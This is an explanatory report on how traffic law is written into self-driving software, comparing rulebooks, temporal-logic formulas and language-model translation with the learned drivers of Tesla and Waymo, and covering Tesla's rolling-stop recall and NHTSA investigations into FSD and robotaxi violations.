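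About 64% of the takeovers happened in situations the system wasn't designed for. Most of these involved road users that the software could not detect, such as bicycles and heavy vehicles. In the other 36%, the car got stuck at a junction because its software could not determine whether another vehicle was parked or moving slowly, and its cautious rules made it wait. Better perception would help in both cases. But always choosing the most conservative manoeuvre also has a drawback, since the engine can't weigh a small breach of one rule against a large breach of another.

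### Rulebooks and the stopped van

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for deciding which rule takes priority when rules conflict. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the parts supplier Aptiv.

Each rule in a rulebook scores how badly an outcome breaks it, and zero means full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the time the car spends above 45, so a car that has to speed will do so as briefly as possible. For hitting a person, it could be the energy transferred to their body, so a car that can't avoid the collision will at least slow down. A rulebook doesn't exclude any outcome, so when every option is bad, the planner still has to choose the least bad one.

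The rulebook also ranks the rules, though it need not rank every pair. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if this condition holds:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may break a rule more badly than y only if y breaks a more important rule more badly than x.

Suppose a van has stopped partly in the car's lane, and a cyclist is standing beside it. The lane has a solid line on its far side, and nothing is coming the other way. The car should leave the cyclist 1.5 m, but staying in the lane would leave only 0.5 m. This example adapts one from Censi and colleagues, and the scores are:

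| Trajectory | Blocked by the van | Clearance shortfall | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 1.0 m | 0 |
| Cross the line by half a metre | 0 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Cross the line by a metre | 0 | 0 | 1.0 m |

If getting past the cyclist ranks highest, followed by clearance and then the line, the car crosses the line by a metre, because waiting does worse on the top rule and the other two options do worse on clearance. If the line ranks above clearance, the car squeezes past half a metre from the cyclist. If getting past ranks lowest, the car waits. Avoiding collisions would rank above all three rules, but none of these trajectories causes a collision.

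If the rulebook doesn't rank clearance against the line, all three ways past the van beat waiting, but none of them beats another. A lower rule, such as keeping the route short, can't break the tie, because only a higher-ranked rule can excuse a violation. The planner may therefore choose any of the three, including the one that passes closest to the cyclist.

Censi and colleagues regard this freedom as useful because a regulator could fix the rankings that matter to the public and leave the rest to manufacturers. They prove that manufacturers can rank two previously unranked rules against each other, or add a new rule at the bottom, without reversing any preference already fixed. However, manufacturers have to complete the ranking before the planner uses it, so they will decide how to rank any important pair that the regulator overlooks.

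The researchers tried different rankings in the planner of nuTonomy's test car. With clearance first, the car crossed the lane boundary to pass a stationary vehicle, and with lane keeping first it stayed inside. In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the collision would be at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority, the car stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle travelling the wrong way. A ranking can therefore lead the planner to choose a harder crash because the car would not be at fault. The paper argues that the public should debate such rankings and that engineers should not choose them alone.

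The number of rules is another difficulty. NuTonomy's working rulebook had about 15, and the company estimated that it would need about 200 to cover all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs to rank. Sorting them into about a dozen priority groups, as the company planned, leaves 66 pairs of groups to rank, plus any conflicts within a group.

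### Turning a law into a formula

Researchers have to translate a traffic law into a form a computer can evaluate before they can rank it. In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues did this for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They collected statutes and court decisions, restated each rule in precise ordinary language that lawyers could check, and defined basic terms such as "in the same lane". They then combined these terms in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic.

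Their rule on following distance requires a car to stay far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead stops suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has three seconds to restore the gap. With shortened names, the formula is:

G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) ) ⇒ safe_distance )

G means "at every moment", O[0, 3 s] means "at least once in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⇒ mean "and", "not" and "implies". A vehicle has begun to cut in if it is cutting in now but wasn't at the previous moment. The formula therefore requires the car to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle began cutting in during the last three seconds.

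Each term has its own definition. For example, a vehicle is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, including the car's, and is angled towards the car's lane. The safe distance formula is the same as in RSS, but without the follower's acceleration during the response time.

The researchers set the car's braking at 10 m/s², that of the car ahead at 10.5 m/s², and the response time at 0.3 seconds. With both cars travelling at 20 m/s, the required gap is about 7 m, compared with 56.5 m in the RSS example.

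### How human drivers scored

Maierhofer and colleagues applied their formulas to more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasted only several seconds.

| Rule | Share of vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 77.9% |
| Don't brake without reason | 94.9% |
| Don't pass faster on the right | 99.2% |
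| Don't obstruct traffic | 99.8% |
| All the rules tested | 36.6% |

The failure rates for the separate rules add up to about 65%, and 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so few vehicles broke two. Drivers probably speed when the road ahead is clear and follow too closely when it isn't.

The required gap is only 7 m when both vehicles are doing 72 km/h, but it grows quickly when the follower is faster. A car doing 130 km/h behind a lorry doing 90 km/h needs about 46 m, so many of the distance failures may come from drivers who approached a slower vehicle before braking or changing lanes.

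*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a follow-up on junctions by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, includes a formula for stop signs. It requires a car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the stop line before crossing it. About 90% of the recorded vehicles complied, but most of them never passed a stop sign, so compliance among those that did was lower. The vehicles that broke the rule mostly rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just beyond it.

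It isn't clear how far these scores measure lawbreaking. A driver who stops for one second breaks the three-second formula, but a police officer might well accept that as a proper stop. The formulas work better for testing a self-driving car's planned trajectory than for describing traffic, because the car can measure its own distances. The motorway paper argues that such a car could obey the rules strictly without disrupting the traffic around it.

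### What people consider reasonable

A car can obey every formula and still drive in a way that people dislike. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested whether written rules could predict people's preferences in *The Reasonable Crowd*. The team, most of whom worked at the self-driving car company Motional, recruited 65 people online, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. Participants watched pairs of simulated videos of a car handling the same scene in two ways, and chose the more reasonable one. They made 40,560 judgments about 1,682 pairs from 92 scenes.

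Experts had written 14 rules and ranked them in a rulebook without seeing these judgments. The rulebook matched the crowd's overall preference on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare. It could not compare 118 pairs, mostly because the experts had left clearance on the left and clearance on the right unranked. A random forest, a learned model that combines many decision trees, reached 82.3% using only the scores from the same 14 rules. The median participant agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time.

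A rulebook written in advance therefore came within about five percentage points of a typical person. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because people disagree. But on pairs where more than nine in ten participants made the same choice, the rulebook still got about 13% wrong, even with a small decision tree to settle the pairs it couldn't compare. The random forest got about 7% wrong.

Helou and colleagues traced some of these errors to missing rules, including one on giving way to pedestrians at a crossing. Others came from badly chosen numbers. For example, a lane change ranked higher under the rulebook because it left more room for pedestrians who were off the road, but none of the 14 people who compared the two options preferred it.

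Strict ranking caused a different kind of error. In one pair, the car either drove very close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 participants preferred the car to stray. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side higher, so even a slight breach outweighed the close pass. The stopped van raises the same problem. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data, but this would allow a car to break its more important rules slightly.

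Strict ranking also prevented a worse error in another pair, where the car hit either a pedestrian or a vehicle. The rulebook matched most participants' preference for hitting the vehicle, but the random forest gave the opposite answer. Few people would accept that mistake in return for a few more points of average accuracy.

The study covered only sunny weather and had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. The other road users did not react to the car, and participants found it hard to judge speed and comfort from a video. The results are therefore better evidence about the ranking of rules for clearance and lane position than about driving in general.

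### "Due care" and other vague terms

The main objection to writing traffic law as formulas is that the law depends on terms such as "due care" and "reasonable distance", which have no fixed meaning. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) calls traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined" but still proposes a method for formalising them.

In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues dealt with vague terms in two stages. They first wrote the rule with terms such as "safe distance" left abstract, then gave each term a concrete definition. They verified the second stage with a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs. A theorem prover can confirm that a monitor computes the distance as defined, but not that a judge would consider that distance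 safe.

The motorway paper gives a reason to replace vague terms when the driver is a computer. Courts need flexible wording because they often decide cases with little evidence, but a self-driving car records the traffic around it and can check precise rules. In the junction paper, Maierhofer and colleagues used court decisions and legal commentary to define what it means to endanger another vehicle. Under their definition, a car must not make the other vehicle brake at 1 m/s² or harder when it is within 15 m. The car must also leave the shared part of the junction at least a second before the other vehicle arrives, or wait half a second after it has left. Because these numbers are explicit, a lawyer could dispute any of them.

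Exceptions are harder to define. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, list 20 rules about solid white lines from German court decisions. One allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases". Another forbids crossing it to pass a vehicle that has stopped to turn left. A programmer can write down the second rule, if the car's perception system can detect why the vehicle has stopped. For the first, someone has to decide in advance whether, for example, a van with a cyclist beside it counts as exceptional.

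"Due care" is even harder to formalise because it covers whatever a situation turns out to require. Engineers can write rules for parts of it, such as slowing down where the view is blocked, but no list of parts is complete. The objection is therefore right about open-ended duties but overstated for distances and times, where the difficulty is agreeing on a number. Learned models don't avoid the problem. A model trained on human driving also learns some way of handling solid lines and stopped vans, but a lawyer can't inspect it because nobody wrote it down.

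### Using language models to translate the law

Writing formulas by hand takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have started using language models to write them. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an early example called TR2MTL. TR2MTL used models including GPT-4 to translate rules from German law and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, into temporal logic.

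Zin and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translate their 20 solid-line rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Given 19 worked examples, the model translated 60% of the rules correctly. When the researchers first restated the rules in a simplified form of English, it translated 55% correctly. The best method used no examples and had the model identify who must or must not do what, describe the driving scene and then write the code. It translated 75% correctly, only three more rules than the method with worked examples.

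All three methods failed on the same three rules. One of these forbids drivers to begin overtaking where the lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line. In a different rule, which mentions a lane for traffic going straight ahead or left, one method replaced "or" with "and". Code with a mistake like that may still run, so a person has to compare each translation with the law.

The model also tended to keep vague terms as labels, such as a condition called "safe distance" with no distance specified. Newer models would probably make fewer logical mistakes, but they still couldn't extract a number from a law that doesn't contain one.

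A car must also work out which laws apply to the scene in front of it. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and used 227 labels, such as "T-intersection", to describe where each one applied. Without extra training, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, found 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels it proposed were correct. Training a short input for each label raised that 19% to 76% and barely changed the share of correct labels the model found.

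They next had the model state what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of road and traffic conditions. Its score rose from 0.23 to 0.73 for obligations and from 0.15 to 0.77 for prohibitions. The score counts words shared with human-written answers, where 1 is a perfect match, so it only roughly measures whether the legal meaning is right. An error rate of this size would be far too high for rules that control a car without human review.

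Jian and colleagues also used their rules to monitor 20 self-driving systems in a Chinese national competition. The cars drove on real roads with simulated traffic, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations, and experts confirmed the results. Seventeen systems illegally crossed lane markings, such as double yellow lines. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings.

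The researchers suggest that many of these systems represent other road users only as objects to avoid, without recording who has priority.

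## Tesla's move from written rules to a network trained on human driving

In October 2020 Tesla gave some of its cars a written rule that let them roll through stop signs. It switched the rule off in early 2022 and has since replaced nearly all its hand-written driving code with a neural network trained on recordings of human drivers. Those drivers also seldom stop completely at stop signs, so Tesla had to find another way to make its cars stop fully.

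### The rolling-stop recall

The rule belonged to a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and remains responsible for the car. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for passing a stop sign without stopping:

- The driver had enabled the function in the FSD profile settings.
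- The car was approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- The car had detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It could see well enough on the approach.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The car went through at 0.1 to 5.6 mph if all seven conditions were met, and otherwise came to a complete stop.

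Tesla met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function. On 20 January it decided on a software recall, a formal notice to NHTSA that a company is correcting a safety defect in its software. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla disabled the function with an over-the-air update, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused.

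Tesla could state exactly when these cars rolled through stop signs, so NHTSA didn't have to work this out from crash reports. The correction was just as exact, since the cars already had a full-stop behaviour to revert to. The rule still depended on perception, so a car that failed to detect a cyclist could have rolled into the junction in front of them.

The first condition also made obeying a traffic law a matter of driver preference. Profile settings suit choices about comfort, but the law requires drivers to stop at stop signs whatever they prefer.

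### From written code to a single network

*Cars that learn from humans*, a chapter of Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, describes how the company's older software identified lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and signals in camera images, then applied rules such as stopping at red lights and staying out of oncoming traffic. Engineers had written hundreds of thousands of lines of code to apply those rules to complicated scenes.

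In December 2022 Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, showed Musk a planner that learned its path from human driving. At first it worked alongside the written rules. Shroff's team demonstrated it on a road littered with bins and fallen traffic cones, where the car wove around the obstacles and crossed lane lines when it had to. The team found that the network worked poorly until it had trained on about a million video clips, and became very good after 1.5 million.

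In August 2023, Musk livestreamed a drive with FSD version 12, Tesla's new driving software. He said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had "basically none of that" (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). No line of code in version 12 told the car to stop at a stop sign, slow down for a speed bump or leave room for a cyclist.

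In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said that the network receives video from seven or eight cameras, the route, and the car's speed and other motion data. Thirty seconds of this comes to about two billion tokens, the small pieces into which a network's input is divided. The output is roughly two tokens, one for the next steering action and one for the next acceleration. In a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, he also listed maps, sound and custom prompts among the inputs.

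Prompts might let drivers choose a driving style, but the network would have to learn what each style means. Nobody could look up which traffic laws a style breaks, the way NHTSA could with the rolling-stop setting.

The network can also produce auxiliary outputs that engineers use to train and debug it, such as the positions of other vehicles, traffic lights, signs, road boundaries, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, and explanations in plain language. Elluswamy argues that these outputs provide some guarantees about safety. They can help engineers check whether the network detected a stop sign, but detection doesn't ensure that the car will stop. In a February 2026 talk with the same title as the June one, he said Tesla can attach these outputs during training and detach them in the car. A written rule about stop lines can only be applied if the system identifies the stop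 line, and a network that goes straight from images to steering and braking may not do so.

Each car runs copies of the network on two chips, which cross-check each other. This protects against a failed chip, but much less against bad driving behaviour the network has learned, because both copies are likely to share it. Waymo, which criticises reliance on end-to-end learning alone, adds a separate safety check to its own learned driver. Elluswamy did not mention such a check in his 2025 talk, though Tesla may have one.

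### The puddle and the oncoming lane

Elluswamy says Tesla kept separate modules for a long time because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values is really difficult". One of his examples is braking for an obstacle, which makes the ride slow if done early and uncomfortable if done late. The best moment to brake depends on the speed, the situation and the passenger, so he doubts that anyone can write it in code very well.

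Elluswamy's best-known example is a large puddle on a two-way road. The car can drive through it or go around it in the oncoming lane. Programmers could write rules against both, but the software would then have to choose which one to break. He calls this a "tiny trolley problem", after the philosophers' puzzle about choosing between two harms. The answer depends on whether another car is coming and whether enough of the road is visible to tell. In his example, the road is visible far ahead and the oncoming lane is empty, so the car goes around.

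He thinks a network can learn such judgments from people. Teslarati quotes him as writing that, with human data, "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans value".

Part of the puddle problem is easier to write as a rule than he suggests. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and needs four seconds in the oncoming lane, where other cars may be doing 15 m/s. In that time, it and an oncoming car would close a gap of (10 + 15) × 4 = 100 m. So the rule could be to go around the puddle only if the car can see at least 100 m of empty oncoming lane, plus a margin. A rulebook like the one Censi and colleagues proposed could rank this rule above avoiding the puddle, and avoiding the puddle above staying in the lane.

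It is much harder to write down how bad the puddle is. A shallow one may not justify leaving the lane, while a deep one could hide a hole. Somebody would have to choose a score for each depth and speed, and the car would have to judge the depth from camera images. Elluswamy is probably right that learning works better for scores like these, although Helou and colleagues' study shows that a learned model can do better on average and still make a serious mistake.

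Elluswamy also describes a Tesla that waited for some chickens to cross the road, including a straggler, and a Tesla that backed up and went around geese that were standing still. He jokes that modular software would need a "chicken leg detector" to tell the difference. This is a good argument for learning to recognise what an animal is about to do, but a weaker one for learning how to respond. Once the software can recognise that a chicken is crossing, a rule to wait for it is easy to write.

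The puddle also suits his argument because most drivers would handle it sensibly, so a network that copied them would too. Stop signs are a harder test because the law requires a full stop and most drivers don't make one.

### Copying drivers who don't stop

During the 2023 livestream, the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted line without halting. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reported that Musk said about 5% of people actually stop. Elluswamy, who was in the car, corrected him, saying that according to Tesla's data only 0.5% do.

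It isn't clear what the 0.5% measures. Kothari's wording suggests it is the share of people who stop at a stop sign, while Notebookcheck's suggests it is the share of drivers who stop completely at every one. The second figure would be lower, because a driver who stops at nine signs out of ten would not count.

Suppose it means that drivers come to a complete stop on 0.5% of the occasions when they reach a stop sign. Suppose also that everyone else slows to 3 mph. If a model has to predict one lowest speed v for all these approaches, and training penalises the square of its error, the average penalty is:

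L(v) = 0.995 × (3 − v)² + 0.005 × v²

The penalty is smallest when v = 0.995 × 3 = 2.985 mph. A model that always stopped, as the law requires, would have a penalty 200 times as large, so training would push the model away from legal driving.

Other kinds of imitation learning give different results. A model that picks the most common behaviour would always roll through, while one that reproduces each behaviour as often as it appears in the recordings would stop once in every 200 approaches. The next table shows how the results for all three change as full stops become a larger share of the training data.

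| Share of full stops in the data | Model that predicts the average speed | Model that picks the most common behaviour | Model that reproduces the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Rolls at 2.99 mph | Rolls at 3 mph | Stops 1 time in 200 |
| 60% | Rolls at 1.2 mph | Stops | Stops 3 times in 5 |
| 97% | Rolls at 0.09 mph | Stops | Stops 97 times in 100 |
| 100% | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Tesla's network is far more complicated than any of these. It sets steering and acceleration many times during each approach and responds to the details of the scene, and small copying errors can build up. Tesla can also use reinforcement learning, which could penalise a rolling stop directly. But the basic problem remains for any part of the training that rewards similarity to ordinary drivers.

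Speeding raises the same problem, since it was common in the German motorway recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues studied. A company could discard every clip in which someone speeds, but it would lose a lot of otherwise skilful driving. The remaining clips might also show more heavy traffic, where drivers can't speed, and less driving on open roads.

### Is choosing the data a way of writing a rule?

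Musk said during the livestream that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. If the car he was driving already had that training, the training hadn't worked reliably.

According to Tesla Oracle's (2023) account of the same livestream, Tesla usually corrected a bad decision by giving the network more video of the situation, preferably from good drivers. Tesla presumably did this with full stops, either by adding recordings of them or by giving them more weight. With the numbers above, each full stop would need 199 times the weight of a rolling stop for the two groups to have equal total weight. Deleting the rolling stops would be simpler, but it would leave only 5,000 examples from a million recorded approaches.

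Someone at Tesla therefore had to decide that a proper stop means zero speed, and to select recordings accordingly. That decision works like a written rule, and it may be written into the software, since Tesla Oracle reports that the software for selecting data combines code and AI. Elluswamy's claim that the network learns human values from human data needs qualifying, because at stop signs Tesla chose recordings that satisfy the law over ones that show what people usually do.

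The choice of training clips also shapes the rest of the network's driving. According to Isaacson, people in Buffalo, New York, graded clips of human driving, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Tesla trained the network only on clips where the driver had handled the situation well. This standard is as vague as "due care" in traffic law, and the graders had to interpret it for each clip.

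Selecting training recordings gives Tesla less control than the setting it switched off in 2022, because it makes a full stop more likely without ruling out a rolling one. The network may also learn a different rule from the one Tesla intended. Many drivers who stop completely probably do so because another car is coming or someone is crossing, so a network trained on full stops might learn to stop for traffic and keep rolling through empty junctions. To teach it to stop for the sign, Tesla would need recordings of people stopping at empty junctions, which must be rarer than full stops in general.

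Elluswamy acknowledges that the network has to learn the correct reason for an action from its two billion tokens of input, and must not learn that shaking tree branches are a reason to brake. The advantage of teaching by example is that the network can also learn sensible exceptions, such as moving off when a police officer waves it through.

Another pressure came from how Tesla measured progress. Musk told the team to maximise the number of miles its cars drove before a person intervened, and the engineers rang a gong whenever they fixed a cause of interventions. Counting interventions is a reasonable way to find dangerous mistakes but a poor way to find rolling stops, because a driver who rolls through stop signs has no reason to take over when the car does the same. The measure could even count against a car that waits. When Musk tried the learned planner in April 2023, he intervened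 only a few times, once to press the accelerator because the car was too deferential at a four-way stop.

Tesla could test whether its selection has worked by running the network through 30,000 stop signs. If it stopped completely at every one, and the tests were independent and typical of real junctions, engineers could be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000. This would not guarantee that the network always stops, and they would have to repeat the test for each new version.

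Most of that testing would have to happen in simulation. Tesla has trained a second network to generate realistic video of what the cameras would see after each action, so that engineers can replay an old mistake with new software. In the February 2026 talk, Elluswamy showed a replay of a car that had driven too close to a pedestrian with a dog, in which the new software gave them more room. He said that "the stop sign is missing but that's not the important detail". The missing sign didn't matter in that test, but the simulator needs more work to reproduce stop signs reliably before anyone uses it to count rolling stops.

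### The investigation of traffic violations

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into whether FSD breaks traffic laws. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million vehicles and 58 reports, which include 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The investigation concerns only supervised driving, in which a person is legally responsible for the car.

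The reports mostly describe cars running red lights or entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. For red lights, NHTSA had six crash reports, four involving injuries, along with 18 complaints and a media report about how FSD handled them. In at least some of the crashes, the car seemed to have stopped before driving on. Some drivers also complained that the car went straight from a turn-only lane.

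These reports differ in strength. The complaints are drivers' allegations, while the crash reports come from manufacturers, which must file them when a driver-assistance system was active shortly before a crash. NHTSA itself said it had identified incidents in which FSD's commands led to violations. But it opened the case to find out how often this happens and how dangerous it is, and it has not found a defect.

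NHTSA is especially interested in whether the driver has a fair chance to intervene. A driver who sees the car stop at a red light may reasonably relax, and then has very little time to react if the car starts moving again before the light changes.

Red-light crashes may well have a different cause from rolling stops. Few people deliberately drive through a red light after waiting at it, so the network probably didn't copy this from its training data. It might have misread the signal, or responded to one meant for another lane. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about the junction contributed to the errors. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to correct the problem there, but that doesn't show how the cars behave at other junctions with a similar layout.

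Tesla did not immediately comment when the investigation opened, but it released an FSD update that week (Carrier Management, 2025). By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked for a timeline of each crash, showing how the car had classified signals and lane markings and what it had planned to do. These questions suit modular software, but with an end-to-end network, the answers on classification may have to come from the auxiliary outputs, which don't necessarily show why the car acted as it did.

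In January 2026, Tesla told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand (NHTSA, 2026). In March, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave the company until 13 April to describe its tests and the changes it had made. As of early December 2026, the case appears to be still at the preliminary stage, with no recall. Electrek reports that the FSD investigation NHTSA moved to a more advanced stage in March was a separate case about crashes in poor visibility.

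The 2022 recall took ten days from the first meeting to Tesla's decision. The comparison is a little unfair, because a single deliberate function is easier to investigate than several kinds of mistake, and any company would need time to search thousands of records. Still, in 2022 Tesla could explain the cause by listing seven conditions, and could remove it without changing anything else.

### Crashes with an unclear cause

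Later reports are harder to interpret. In August 2026 a driver alleged that FSD had failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly hit a train, according to *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026). This is one person's account, but it involves a recent version of the software and a type of violation that NHTSA had already asked Tesla about.

In July 2025, a Tesla in New Jersey failed to stop at a stop sign and hit another car, killing the other car's 82-year-old driver, according to state police. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a report in which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance had been engaged. The public record doesn't establish whether this was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system. Manufacturers also have to report a crash if the system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before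 impact, so the report alone doesn't prove that software was driving when the car reached the sign.

Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe the same difficulty with redacted federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The difficulty matters in cases like a crash in Texas, where a Tesla with driver assistance on drove into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Unlike the complaints about FSD, this account of the driver's role comes from an investigator.

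### Robotaxis and school zones

When no driver supervises the car, a traffic violation can be attributed only to the software. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with safety monitors. Passengers soon posted videos of the cars breaking traffic rules. In one, a robotaxi accelerated to 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, according to Wccftech's *NHTSA Has Reportedly Approached Tesla As Its Robotaxis Violated Lane Discipline*. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025) reported that Tesla told NHTSA its answers to the agency's safety questions about the service were confidential business information.

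By June 2026 Tesla was running robotaxis without monitors in Austin, Houston and Dallas. In September it began using the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Without a brake pedal, a passenger can't slow the car if it drives too fast.

That month NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that on 9 October the agency opened a review, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, to decide whether to grant the petition. The evidence supplied with the petition was three links to videos, and there were no reported crashes or injuries. NHTSA has not yet endorsed the allegation.

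If the allegation is correct, there are at least two possible explanations. A school-zone limit often applies only at certain times or when lights are flashing, so the network may not detect when it is in force. Or the network may detect the zone but drive through it at the speed human drivers usually do. Training on more examples of active school zones might solve the first problem, but would make the second worse unless Tesla removed the examples in which drivers were speeding. A written speed cap would deal with the second problem directly but wouldn't help with the first.

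### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's main reply to its critics is that FSD prevents crashes. In June 2026 Elluswamy said that over 10 billion miles, driving with FSD had been twice as safe as driving manually, even in cars with active safety features such as automatic braking. In February he had said that cars using FSD travelled at least twice as far between collisions as manually driven cars, both on and off highways.

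Over ten billion miles, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the figure is for FSD with a human supervisor, who can take over before a mistake becomes a crash. It doesn't measure how safe the same network would be without a supervisor, in a Cybercab.

Drivers also choose when to use FSD, which can distort comparisons with manual driving. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 0.1 collisions per million miles on easy trips and 0.5 on difficult ones, whoever is driving. If 90% of FSD miles are easy, its rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. If only half of manual miles are easy, the manual rate is 0.30. FSD would then appear more than twice as safe even though it prevented no crashes. Tesla's separate figures for highways remove some of this problem, but the comparison also needs to account for weather, time of day and the difficulty of the route.

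US senator Ed Markey raised similar doubts in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA. Citing a Reuters investigation, he called the analysis behind Tesla's claims "weak and misleading" and criticised gaps in the data NHTSA collects (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

Even a perfect comparison of crash rates would not measure how well FSD obeys the law, because a car can illegally roll through an empty junction without crashing. Tesla's rolling-stop function was available for 15 months before the recall, and the company knew of no crashes caused by the function.

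## Waymo's learned driver, its separate safety check and the school bus violations

Alphabet's self-driving company, Waymo, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. Like Tesla, it uses a learned model to drive, but it also runs a separate check on every trajectory the model plans. Waymo says this check tests whether the trajectory obeys traffic law as well as the laws of physics.

School buses are a good test of that design because the law on them is easy to state. When a bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers must stop and stay stopped. Schools in Austin and Atlanta have recorded at least 25 violations by Waymo cars, and federal regulators are investigating why the violations continued after a recall.

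### A learned driver and an output check

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a blog post from December 2025, describes one large model with several parts. An encoder combines camera, laser and radar data to detect what is around the car. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around or take another route when a vehicle is on fire ahead, even if the next lane is clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car.

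This model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to reproduce its behaviour. The company also uses reinforcement learning in a simulator, where another model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, the Critic looks for breaches of traffic law as well as dangerous or uncomfortable driving. Waymo therefore applies traffic law in at least two places, the scores used in training and the output check.

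Waymo can train the parts of its model together, as engineers do with an end-to-end model. The parts pass each other long lists of numbers that people can't interpret, but they also produce readable outputs, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Tesla says it can detach outputs like these after training. Waymo keeps them in the car, partly so that the output check can test the model's output against them.

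Waymo's safety check may share the driving model's mistakes. According to the December post, the decoder that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If the model fails to recognise that a lane is closed, the check may receive the same wrong information and approve a plan to drive in that lane. The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested had this problem too. Waymo calls its check independent, but neither post explains whether the check has its own perception.

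### A "hard backstop" that is also AI-based

The August post says the output check acts as a "hard backstop" if a proposed path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The same passage calls the check "AI-based" and says it uses techniques like reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". A hard backstop sounds like a written rule, but the rest of the description makes the check sound like another learned model that might be wrong.

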